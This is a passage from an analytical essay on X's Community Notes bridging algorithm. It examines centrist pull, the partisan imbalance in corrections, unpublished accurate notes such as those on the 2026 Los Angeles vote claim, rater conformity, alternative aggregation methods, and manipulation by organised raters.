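Left and right rate each note the same, so the best fit gives both notes a factor of zero. The intercept then depends only on the average rating, which is higher for the wings' claim. The compromise would score higher if most raters were moderates. With six raters in the centre and two on each wing, it would average 0.6 and the wings' claim 0.4. The rater pool can therefore create a pull towards the middle, even though the formula doesn't favour moderate content. On X this pull is probably limited, since the more active raters form a left-wing and a right-wing cluster.

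When Konya and colleagues applied the model to the peacebuilders' statements, they looked for statements with a factor near 0 and an intercept near 2, and measured each statement's distance from that point. A statement with a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0 would be 2 units away, while one with a factor of 0.5 and an intercept of 1.5 would be only about 0.7 away. A strongly supported statement with a slight slant could therefore come closer to the target than an evenly received one with weak support.

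X does favour notes that left and right rate about equally, because it rejects those whose factor is too far from zero. The notes it accepts may still contain conclusions that one party dislikes.

### The party imbalance in published notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that bridging corrects Republicans more often. If it split the difference between the parties, one would expect it to correct them about equally often. They studied 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading. They inferred the politics of each post's author mainly from the accounts the author followed, and used a language model to read the author's posts where their two methods disagreed.

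| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Proposed notes that reached helpful status | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Share of helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% | 2.3 |

The last ratio is the product of the other two. About half of the imbalance therefore arose when contributors chose which posts to write about, and the other half when raters judged the notes. Among helpful notes, Republicans' share ranged from 63.7% on the economy to 81.9% on health.

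Renault and colleagues checked two alternative explanations for why Republican posts attract more notes. Republicans might post more, but in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats posted more. Or the contributors might mostly be Democrats who target Republicans. That would explain why they proposed more notes on Republican posts, but requiring agreement from both sides should then have reduced the imbalance, and it grew instead. The researchers conclude that raters' political bias can't account for the pattern.

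That conclusion is slightly too strong. A bridging rule removes only part of a rater pool's slant, so a strongly left-wing pool could have produced some of the second ratio. Most other evidence suggests that X's pool is close to balanced, so slant probably doesn't explain the whole ratio. The quality of the notes also matters. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached helpful status. His posts may have been accurate, or his critics may have written argumentative notes that even other Republicans found unhelpful. The comparison adjusts for the topic of the post and the prominence of its author, but not for how well contributors wrote.

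The study shows that bridging doesn't force the parties to receive equal numbers of corrections, but this result doesn't rule out a pull to the centre. If the published notes all expressed a moderate view, and Republican posts were on average further from that view than Democratic ones, Republicans would again receive more notes. The counts therefore don't show whether a party is further from the truth or just further from the centre.

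The content of the notes is better evidence. Renault and colleagues' press release, *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets* (2025), gives three examples. One note explains that a candidate can become US president without winning the popular vote, as happened in 2000 and 2016. Another says that a picture presented as a flooded New York shows Jakarta in 2015, and the third says that leaked footage of a video game is fan-made. None of these is a compromise between opposing views. Three examples prove little about 19,569 helpful notes, but many factual corrections are like these and offer no middle position for the rule to favour.

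A bridging system can also favour centrist positions because of the sources it draws on. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the replacement posts in the Diverse Approval group came at first largely from news outlets with little political slant, along with civil society groups and politicians. The team added outlets with a wider range of slants three weeks later. Until then, the pool of available posts was mostly moderate, however well joint approval was measured.

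The designers reply that they never intended to move everyone to the centre. Stray and colleagues say that their goal is "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus" but to make conflict constructive. Ovadya adds that bridging looks for content that different audiences already receive well, rather than pushing the other side's content at people to change their minds. These replies rebut the claim that centrism is the purpose of bridging, but they don't address whether it is a side effect. The formula and the party counts are better evidence on that question, and they suggest that the criticism mostly fails for notes about checkable facts. The criticism is stronger where a claim depends on framing, because a moderate wording may be the only one that both sides accept.

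### The advantage of the post that is already there

If a rule requires rival factions to agree before anything changes, disagreement preserves the status quo. On X, the disputed post stays up without a note. Each faction can in effect veto a correction, and a veto benefits the post's author.

The rule protects whatever somebody has already posted, which doesn't always favour the established order. If a minister falsely claims that crime has fallen and the factions can't agree on a note, the government benefits. But if an activist falsely claims that a standard vaccine kills thousands of people, the lack of a note hurts the medical establishment.

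Bridging also protects some factions more than others. Suppose supporters of two parties each post 100 false claims, and every claim attracts an accurate note. Members of each party accept 90% of the corrections to their opponents. Members of the first party also accept 80% of the corrections to their own side, while members of the second accept only 50%. If the two sides judge independently, X will correct 72 of the first party's falsehoods and 45 of the second's. The second party will look more honest to anyone who counts notes, but only because its members are more stubborn. For the same reason, the ratio of 2.3 doesn't measure how much more falsehood Republicans post. The true ratio could be higher or lower, depending on how readily each side accepts corrections to its own claims.

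A post without a correction might seem more credible when other posts are corrected. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed that attaching warnings to some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. They explain that people take the lack of a warning as a sign that the story has passed a check. According to MIT News, they ran two online experiments with a total of 6,739 Americans, who saw true and false headlines formatted as they would appear on Facebook.

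Some of this is sensible reasoning. If half of all headlines are false, and checkers put warnings on half of the false ones and none of the true ones, a headline without a warning has only a 33% chance of being false. Readers go wrong when they assume checkers have looked at everything.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labeling some headlines as false had no significant effect on how people rated true headlines without labels. This suggests that the effect is not universal, though it doesn't contradict the original result, which matters most for false headlines that escape a warning. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, however, reports that fact-checks significantly changed how people judged accurate posts that had none.

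It is unclear whether readers of X draw this inference, because notes are so rare there. In the Grok sample, notes were displayed on 7.0% of false posts and 1.6% of true ones. At those rates, a post that starts with a 50% chance of being false still has a 48.6% chance if it carries no note. A missing note is therefore almost no evidence that a post is true. Readers who assumed that Community Notes catches most falsehoods would be badly misled, and more of them might assume this as the system gained a reputation for accuracy.

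MIT News reports that, in the same research, the effect disappeared when true stories carried a "Verified" tag, presumably because readers no longer assumed that unmarked stories had been verified. X could do something similar by displaying notes that confirm a post. It doesn't do so now, so a post that both factions have found accurate looks the same as one they couldn't agree about.

The missing notes would also have been useful. In the community notes experiment just mentioned, people judged misleading posts that carried either a simple expert flag or a community note. For posts that matched the reader's politics, replacing the flag with a note would have raised perceived misleadingness by 2.4 percentage points among Biden supporters and 4.5 among Trump supporters. The gain was about 4.5 points in both groups for politically neutral posts, and there was no significant difference for posts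 from the other side. So a note seems to work better than a flag even when it corrects the reader's own side, and those are the corrections that side is most likely to veto.

Ovadya answers one version of the status-quo charge well by arguing that no ranking of a social media feed is neutral, although critics of bridging sometimes treat the existing one as if it were. Most feeds promote whatever holds people's attention, which rewards divisive posts, and even a chronological feed rewards those who post most often. Nobody chose these systems democratically, and refusing to replace them until everyone approves of the alternative would itself favour the status quo.

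This argument works for feeds because some post will fill each place whichever rule the platform uses. It doesn't transfer to Community Notes, where a post can go without a note. Under alternatives such as majority rule or professional fact-checking, a correction that one faction dislikes could still appear. A defender of X therefore has to argue that a wrong note does more harm than a missing one. The system's designers held this view, and it is reasonable when a note appears to carry the platform's authority. But it depends on how one weighs the two harms, and it is harder to defend for subjects like elections, where a false claim may do its damage within days.

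One objection to bridging in feeds is that it could hinder political change. Austin Clyde argued that algorithms designed to reduce polarization could hurt democracy, and Ovadya, responding to him, accepts that heavy-handed bridging "might stifle the democratic process or hamper necessary activism and advocacy". A campaigner who reports an injustice that most people would rather not hear about will divide audiences at first, even if the report is true. Ovadya proposes more research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict, and wants platforms to let representative citizens' assemblies choose the ranking after hearing from experts and interested parties.

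An assembly could give the choice more legitimacy than a company can. It might decide that the feed should include accurate reports of wrongdoing even when one faction dislikes them. But the platform would then need a way to tell which reports are accurate, and it could not rely on both factions to endorse the ones that one of them dislikes.

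## Correct views that one faction rejects

A bridging rule's coverage is the share of accurate notes it publishes. Coverage can be very low even when precision is high. In June 2026, a false claim about an election in Los Angeles attracted dozens of accurate notes, and X published none of them.

### The missing votes in Los Angeles

Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. Over the next few days, posts on X claimed that a late update to the count had added 24,000 votes and that Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate, had received none of them. One post got 4.6 million views. Pratt was falling from second place to third, and people who thought the election was rigged treated the supposed lack of votes for him as proof.

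DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, explains where the zero came from. The Associated Press reported the count through an automated feed, which updated the candidates in two groups. On the night of 3 June, it first added about 24,000 votes for a group that included the incumbent, Karen Bass, and another challenger, Nithya Raman. It added the votes for Pratt's group sixty seconds later, but somebody had already taken a screenshot. Over the two updates Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521).

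The claim was easy to check because the county had published its results. The press office of California's Democratic governor called it a lie. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's federal prosecutor for Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and said every candidate had received votes in every update. His statement is strong evidence by the reasoning behind bridging, because his own side had more to gain if the claim were true.

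DiResta examined the 60 notes that contributors had proposed by 10 June, on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's results page. Eight defended it without proof. X's own AI tool for drafting notes at first confirmed that the screenshot was genuine but failed to identify the claim as false. X had published none of the 60 notes by 10 June, and in October DiResta (2026) confirmed in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that none had cleared the rating process.

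The rule published neither the accurate notes nor the false ones here, so its coverage was 0 out of 51.

DiResta suspects that one party's raters in effect vetoed the correction. NoteTracker, a public dashboard of Community Notes data, classified nearly all of these notes as "No Consensus" rather than as having too few ratings. Her explanation is probably right, but she doesn't report how left-wing and right-wing raters voted on each note. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* doesn't explain how the dashboard separates the two categories. She also says that most people who rate a note have seen the post, so the raters may have come largely from one side. And because the corrections relied on county officials, some of the disagreement may have been about trust in institutions rather than party.

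### Too few ratings or a split

X gives the same label, "needs more ratings", to notes that few people have rated and to notes that have divided hundreds of raters. The label is accurate only for the first kind. The table illustrates the difference with the two notes that Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev rated. It shows the score each note would get, after X's penalty on notes with few ratings, if ratings kept arriving in the same pattern.

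| Number of ratings | Note B (both sides like it) | Note A (only the left likes it) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

After four ratings, both notes are far below the threshold of 0.40, but more ratings would help only note B.

A platform can fix a shortage of ratings while still requiring agreement between the two sides. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence that was enough to publish five earlier notes. He measures support, opposition and the number of raters separately on each side, so a note needs backing from both. He tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, and it added 35,945 to those that X had published. Raters to whom X had shown notes at random liked these additions about as much as the notes that X published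 but his rule rejected (86% favourable in both cases).

But Laprevotte's rule would do little for a correction that one faction rejects. For the typical note it added, only 6.4% of ratings were "not helpful". The notes that X published but the rule left out were more contested, with a median of 15% "not helpful" ratings. If the Los Angeles notes were as divisive as DiResta believes, the rule would probably have left them out too.

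Often there is no note to rate. In Wack and Warren's sample, 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false had a note calling them misleading, and X displayed such a note on 27.5% of those. So out of 100 posts judged false, about 75 had no such note, 18 had at least one that X didn't show, and 7 had one that X displayed. Bridging can explain the missing notes only on the 18, and some of those notes must have been poor or had too few ratings.

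Their figures also show the effects of writers and raters separately. Contributors were 2.5 times as likely to flag a post that Grok judged false as one it judged true. Once somebody had flagged a post, X was 1.8 times as likely to display a note if Grok judged the post false. The raters therefore also helped distinguish false posts from true ones, though less than the writers did. The raters' contribution may be larger than these figures suggest, because 37% of the displayed notes on "true" posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

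People can also create a split deliberately. ISD describes an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who had claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured. When a note appeared on his posts, he asked his followers to vote it down. Within an hour the note received a surge of "unhelpful" ratings, and then it disappeared. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such requests in 2024, and half of those posts no longer show a note. ISD cautions that it is hard to identify the cause in each case.

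### Notes about elections

Los Angeles was an extreme case of a common pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings in their 2026 *Science Advances* study of 13 countries. They conclude that the algorithm follows each country's main political divide and therefore publishes too few notes on content that activates that divide. For four elections, they compared notes about the election with all notes from the same country, from a month before the vote to a week after.

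| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The size of the problem appears to vary by country. The American publication rate for election notes was less than half the overall rate, while in the other countries it was about a quarter lower. French election notes were published slightly more often than the average note worldwide (12.0%). X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation.

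Notes on posts by the most divisive accounts were the least likely to be published. X published notes on about 3% of the posts by Elon Musk that contributors had tried to correct, and on fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign. Both figures are probably somewhat too low, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could examine only posts still online in March 2025. By then, users had deleted 33% of posts with a published note, compared with 15% of other posts with a proposed note.

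The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody checked the notes for accuracy. An election attracts partisan contributors, and some of their notes argue a position rather than correct an error. A good rule would reject those notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti infer that notes on polarising subjects fail "regardless of their factuality". This follows from the formula when ratings split along party lines, but publication rates alone can't show how many accurate notes the rule rejected.

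They also point out that X chooses how much polarising content goes uncorrected. It could publish more of these notes by lowering the threshold or changing the penalties in the model, but a lower threshold would let through divisive notes that are false as well as ones that are true.

### Counts of accurate notes that X didn't publish

To measure coverage, somebody has to decide which unpublished notes are accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) is the largest attempt. The organisation, which campaigns for stricter moderation, selected 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections. It counted a note as accurate if it explained why the post was misleading, cited a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. By that standard, 209 of the posts (74%) had an accurate note that X hadn't published. Only 20 of the 283 posts displayed a note.

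The 74% in the report's headline is the share of posts, not the share of accurate notes that go unseen, as the headline has it. The researchers included only posts whose notes had more than 150 ratings in total, so the figure isn't representative of all posts. That filter favours contested subjects, but it helps distinguish disagreement among raters from a lack of ratings. All but one of the 209 posts had an accurate note with the status "needs more ratings", even though the notes on each post already had more than 150 in total.

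The accuracy of these notes is clearer in some cases than in others. The largest group of posts, 79, said that the 2020 presidential election was stolen, a claim that courts and election officials had examined at length. But the sample also included a post calling voting machines and postal votes "too risky", which is partly an opinion, and one about the Democratic Party's "goal", which concerns motives. A conservative rater could reject a note on either post without denying any fact.

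ISD's analysts reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and judged 11 accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published only two. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk says X users fight falsehoods*, a separate analysis by *The Washington Post* found that most accurate notes on political posts never appeared.

Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% of the posts carried no note and only 13 did. This is good evidence that readers were seldom warned, but it doesn't show how often raters rejected an accurate note, because users may never have written one for some of the posts.

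In all these counts, the people who judged accuracy did not have to include anyone from the faction that rejected the notes. A critic could object that they replaced the raters' politics with their own. That objection is somewhat reasonable for claims about motives, but very weak for the Los Angeles votes, where a prosecutor from the other side reached the same answer from the county's records. It is safe to conclude that X leaves many accurate political notes unpublished. The proportion is unknown because nobody has graded a random sample of the notes for accuracy.

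### Raters who adapt to the expected outcome

A rule cannot count a minority's judgment if people stop expressing it. In September 2022, the system introduced "Rating Impact", a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final verdict and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a score of at least 5 before they can write notes. Writers lose that right if at least three of their latest five notes are rated "not helpful".

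Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this pushes people to rate as they expect others to. In their model, a contributor balances honesty against the cost of being on the losing side:

rating = ρ × own judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more controversial notes. Suppose Dev privately thinks a note deserves 0.9 but expects an outcome of 0.2. He reports 0.83 on a calm subject, where ρ is 0.9, and 0.55 on a heated one, where ρ is 0.5.

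If all raters report honestly, X's formula recovers each note's underlying helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. The proof assumes that the raters' average viewpoint is known, but Gamba and colleagues showed that it can't be inferred from the ratings. If raters conform, the formula gives at least some notes the wrong score even when the average viewpoint is known.

It also misjudges the raters. In a simplified version of the model, a rater's estimated viewpoint is

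w × true viewpoint + (1 − w) × c

where w falls as more of the notes are controversial, and c is the pull towards the majority's side, here the positive one. With w at 0.7 and c at 0.6, a minority rater whose true viewpoint is −0.5 appears at −0.17, and one at −0.2 appears at +0.04. The algorithm now counts the second person as a member of the majority, so their approval no longer helps a note to bridge the divide.

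Conformity can create false agreement as well as silence. Suppose that, in the earlier example of notes that flatter the left, right-wing raters copy the left's verdict in 40% of cases and judge for themselves in the rest. Both factions would then endorse 63% of the true notes instead of 45%, and 32% of the false ones instead of 7%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 6.4 to 2.0. More notes would appear under the rule, but each would deserve much less trust. If right-wing raters instead expected such notes to fail, conforming to that expectation would keep accurate ones from appearing.

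Alimohammadi and colleagues tested whether people behaved this way by reconstructing raters' viewpoints from June 2022 to May 2023 and comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained there moved closer to the centre, and their average distance from it fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

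Minority raters also seem to have moved away from contested subjects. In the twelve weeks after the change, the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Over a somewhat longer period, the share of posts whose first note became "helpful" rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on other topics.

The model predicts these patterns, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new score from everything else that changed. The system relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which is why the success rate rose on both kinds of topic. Twitter began showing notes to all its American users in October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company at the end of that month. Both events could have changed who took part and what they rated. Alimohammadi and colleagues tried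 to rule out an effect of newcomers by comparing them with people who had joined before October. The earlier group moved further towards the majority, but only by 0.053. The researchers call their comparison of topics descriptive and say it does not identify the mechanism.

The incentive to side with the majority is also limited to notes that reach a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful", because only those affect Rating Impact. A rater who sides with the minority on a note that stays split loses nothing. The safest way to build up a score is therefore to rate notes on scams and fake photographs and avoid those on elections. This explains the retreat from controversial subjects more easily than the shift in viewpoints.

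Writers may also stop contributing. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that most writers have most of their notes go unpublished, and suggests this could affect whether they stay. Laprevotte cites evidence that people whose first note succeeded were far more likely to write another. If so, someone who starts with election rumours is less likely to continue than someone who starts with scams, however accurate their notes are.

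### When few people are right

René Descartes wrote in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that a majority of votes proves little about truths that are hard to discover, because one person is more likely to find them than a whole people. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion may deprive everybody of a truth, and that even if the opinion is false, people lose the clearer understanding they would gain from answering it. The bacterial theory of ulcers is the kind of case both described.

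Anyone could find the Los Angeles correction on the county's website, so it was not a difficult truth of this kind. A majority of raters may well have supported it, but it failed because one side wouldn't accept it. Bridging can miss both difficult truths and truths that one side rejects, but Descartes' argument about difficult truths applies equally to majority rule.

Mill was also defending the freedom to express an opinion, and X doesn't take that away when it leaves a note unpublished, because the author can still post the same words under their own name. But a published note appears beneath someone else's post with the platform's apparent backing, so it is reasonable to require more than the possibility that the note is right.

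The stronger reply is that most minority views on factual questions are wrong. Among 101 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, those who disagree with the majority are right only 2% of the time. The minority does better when the evidence can mislead. In the earlier example where the evidence was misleading on a fifth of questions, the minority was right 21% of the time, and more than nine tenths of its correct answers came from those questions. Descartes was right that a few people sometimes see what most miss, but even then, always siding with the minority would be wrong about four times out of five. The eight notes defending the claim about Pratt also expressed a minority view.

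So a rule for protecting correct minorities needs some way to recognise them. Two proposals are meant to do this without an outside judge of the truth.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec of MIT, with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, published one such method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then pick the answer that turns out more popular than predicted.

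Their best-known example is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. People who know the right answer usually expect others to get it wrong, and people who think it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement, so both groups predict a lot of "yes" answers. As a result, more people answer "no" than predicted.

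Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 65% say yes given that it isn't. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which situation they are in, and they start by thinking the two equally likely. Each person then treats their own hunch as a piece of evidence:

- Someone who leans towards yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.65) = 58%, and so predicts that 79.5% will say yes.
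- Someone who leans towards no puts that chance at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.35) = 22%, and so predicts that 70.6% will say yes.

In reality 65% say yes, and the average prediction is 0.65 × 79.5% + 0.35 × 70.6% = 76.4%. Since "yes" is 11 points less popular than predicted, "no" is 11 points more popular, so the method selects "no". Majority rule would have selected "yes". The method works because everyone's prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 65%, so it must be higher than the actual 65%.

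In tests on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote. X could try it by asking raters to predict how others will rate a note, and could even do this within each faction. If 35% of right-wing raters approved of a correction when the group had predicted 20%, that would suggest some of them knew something the others didn't.

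The method depends on people knowing roughly what others believe, and opposed factions often don't. Suppose 30% of the public believes, falsely, that officials faked an election count. The believers think 35% of people agree with them, while everyone else, who rarely meets a believer, thinks 5% do. The average prediction is 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 5% = 14%. The belief is about twice as popular as predicted, so the method classifies it as true.

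The method also fails if raters vote out of loyalty. If the same share of a faction would reject a note whether or not it was accurate, the faction's votes contain no information about the note's accuracy, and comparing them with predictions can't add any. Raters could also cheat by predicting low approval for notes they want published. Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) is a scoring system that rewards people for predicting well and for giving answers that prove more common than people predicted. Under his assumptions, people do best by answering honestly if everyone else does. But X doesn't pay its raters, so it could offer only standing as a reward.

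### Weighting raters by consistency

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable they are instead of by whether they end up on the winning side. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit X's usual model and note how far each rating differs from the model's prediction.
2. For each rater, average the squares of these differences.
3. Fit the model again, giving each rater a weight of 1 divided by that average.

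If Ann's ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1, her average squared difference is 0.01 and her weight is 100. If Ben's typically differ by 0.5, his average squared difference is 0.25 and his weight is 4, so Ann counts 25 times as much as Ben. Since the prediction already accounts for viewpoint, Dev can disagree with the left on every note and keep a high weight, as long as he does so predictably. Under Rating Impact, the same disagreements would count against him whenever a note reached a verdict he had opposed.

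The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, using each week's model to predict the next week's ratings. The average error was 5.7% smaller than with X's model, and the median error was 28% smaller. This improvement shows that a platform can discount erratic raters without requiring agreement. But the test only measured how well the method predicts people's ratings, so it doesn't show whether the resulting notes were more accurate.

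Predictability is a poor guide to accuracy in the cases that matter most here. A loyal partisan whose ratings always fall within 0.1 of what the model predicts from her viewpoint has a weight of about 100. A conservative who checks the links might also rate within 0.1 of the prediction on eight notes out of ten, but depart from it by 0.8 on the other two, where he finds that his own side is wrong. His average squared difference is 0.136, which gives him a weight of about 7, so the partisan's ratings count nearly 14 times as much as his.

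Their proof that these weights give the most precise scores doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that ratings are honest and that their errors are random and unrelated between raters. Under those assumptions, any departure from the model is noise. In Los Angeles, however, a right-wing rater who opened the county's results page and accepted the correction would have departed from the model for a good reason.

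## Whether bridging filters propaganda better than majority rule

Propaganda here means false claims that people spread to serve a party, a government or a cause. A simple majority rule might have published the Los Angeles correction, but it would also publish any falsehood that a large enough faction wanted under its opponents' posts.

Suppose one faction makes up 60% of the raters and the other makes up 40%. Majority rule publishes a note if at least half of all raters approve of it. The bridging rule publishes a note if at least half of each faction approves.

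| Note | Larger faction approves | Smaller faction approves | All raters | Majority rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood that suits the larger faction | 90% | 10% | 58% | Publishes | Blocks |
| Falsehood that suits the smaller faction | 10% | 90% | 42% | Blocks | Blocks |
| Truth that hurts the larger faction | 30% | 95% | 56% | Publishes | Blocks |
| Truth that hurts the smaller faction | 95% | 30% | 69% | Publishes | Blocks |
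| Falsehood that both factions like | 70% | 65% | 68% | Publishes | Publishes |

Majority rule stops only the smaller faction's propaganda. If 84% of the larger faction approve of a note, it goes up even if everyone in the smaller faction rejects it. The smaller faction can't do the same with only 40% of the votes. Bridging takes this power away from the larger faction, but it also blocks both of the truths that one side dislikes. It makes notes easier to block, too. Opponents need more than half of the pool to stop a note under majority rule, but under bridging they need just over half of the smaller faction, which is little more than a fifth of the pool.

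The result depends heavily on the larger faction's share of the pool. With the same approval rates in a pool split 80 to 20, approval of the falsehood that suits the larger faction rises to 74%, while approval of the truth that hurts it falls to 43%, too low to pass. Majority rule then publishes the dominant faction's propaganda and blocks corrections to it. In an evenly split pool, neither faction can get a note published alone unless its members are unanimous, so majority rule is less vulnerable to this problem and bridging improves on it less.

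Majority rule has a mathematical justification. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that counts all voters equally, favours neither option in advance, and lets a single change of vote break a tie. The bridging rule in the table doesn't count voters equally, because 20 approvals from a faction of 40 count as much as 30 from a faction of 60. It also favours one option, because not publishing wins whenever the factions disagree. Laprevotte points out that nobody has proved a similar result about what bridging guarantees, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

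Bridging makes Community Notes less likely to publish a false note that spreads propaganda under someone else's post, but more likely to leave propaganda in a post uncorrected. Missing notes are probably the larger risk, because most people who want to spread a falsehood on X will post it themselves, which requires nobody's approval. Ranking posts in the feed by cross-faction approval would filter propaganda more directly, because one-sided falsehoods would lose readers.

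### Twitter's test against its old rule

Twitter's staff tested bridging against a stricter rule than a simple majority. Under that rule, used until early 2022, a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters. If everyone in the 60–40 pool voted, none of the five notes in the table would reach 84%. Even if the whole larger faction approved, a note would also need approval from 60% of the smaller one. The old rule was vulnerable because people choose which notes to rate. If 21 of a note's 25 raters came from one side and all 21 approved, it reached 84% without any support from the other side.

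In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not contributors, using 38 notes from the previous month. They compared agreement with a post's main claim among people who did and didn't see its note, and asked a separate group whether the note was helpful. The table compares notes that the bridging model picked with notes that passed the 84% rule. Margins of error are in brackets.

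| | Bridging | 84% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fall in agreement with the post | 41% | 22% |
| Democrats who found the notes helpful | 75% (±6) | 71% (±3) |
| Independents who found them helpful | 51% (±9) | 41% (±5) |
| Republicans who found them helpful | 47% (±12) | 35% (±6) |

The notes did better with every group, and the gap between the parties narrowed from 36 points to 28, as supporters of bridging would hope. But the margins of error are wide enough that the gain among Republicans could be due to chance.

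The comparison also favours bridging in ways that have little to do with factions. If respondents saw each note about equally often, the bridging model picked only about 9 of the 38 notes, while the 84% rule picked about 34. A higher threshold might have improved the supermajority rule's results too. Before weighting, about 32% of people who saw no note agreed with the posts behind the bridging picks, compared with 23% for the posts behind the 84% rule's picks. With notes, agreement was about 20% for both sets. Part of the larger fall under bridging may therefore reflect that more people believed those posts to begin with.

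Wojcik and colleagues also used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which usually makes the chosen one look better than it is. In their next survey, the chosen model's effect was the 26% mentioned earlier, down from 41%. Part of the drop may be because that survey included some notes just below the publication threshold. It did not include the 84% rule for comparison.

The test measured persuasion and appeal across parties. Its biggest gap is that it couldn't show which rule was better at rejecting false notes, because the researchers had removed three notes with factual errors before the December survey. They were right to do this to avoid misinforming participants.

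In the later survey, notes made people less likely to agree with a post's main claim but had no significant effect on whether they called it accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept the correction and still feel the post expresses a larger truth. If so, even a well-chosen note may leave much of propaganda's effect intact.

### What changed when Twitter switched

Twitter adopted bridging on 28 February 2022 and told contributors that a majority would no longer decide. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Raters divided less neatly into two camps, and this was also true of those who took part in both periods. However, the share of relationships between raters and writers that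 were negative rose from 32% to 39%.

Raters' behavior seems to have changed under bridging, and the rule may have caused the change. Bridging rewards bloc voting less, so raters may have started judging notes on their merits. They may also have started conforming, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The number of contributors was also growing at the time, and the data can't separate these explanations.

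To see whether quality improved, Bertani and colleagues paid outsiders to rate the helpfulness, not the accuracy, of 80 notes from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.155). More importantly, they drew the notes at random, whether or not either rule would have published them, so the result compares what contributors wrote before and after the switch and doesn't show which rule selected better notes.

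Nobody has yet applied both rules to the same ratings and had fact-checkers grade the notes on which the rules disagree, though X's data would allow it. Such a study would show how many of the notes that only majority rule would publish are true but unwelcome to one side, and how many are one-sided falsehoods.

### Organised minorities

Propagandists may also try to influence the ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note was. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it left at least 30% unpublished, even though all the raters were still honest.

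Organised raters made the suppression of helpful notes much worse. Depending on the conditions, a group of 5% to 20% of the raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes of one slant while barely affecting other notes. A smaller group was enough when the other raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

These simulations assume that the organised raters are consistent and that nobody at the platform intervenes. X also has safeguards beyond the parts Truong and colleagues tested. Still, the simulated raters followed X's own model of how people rate, which should have made the algorithm's task easier than it is in reality.

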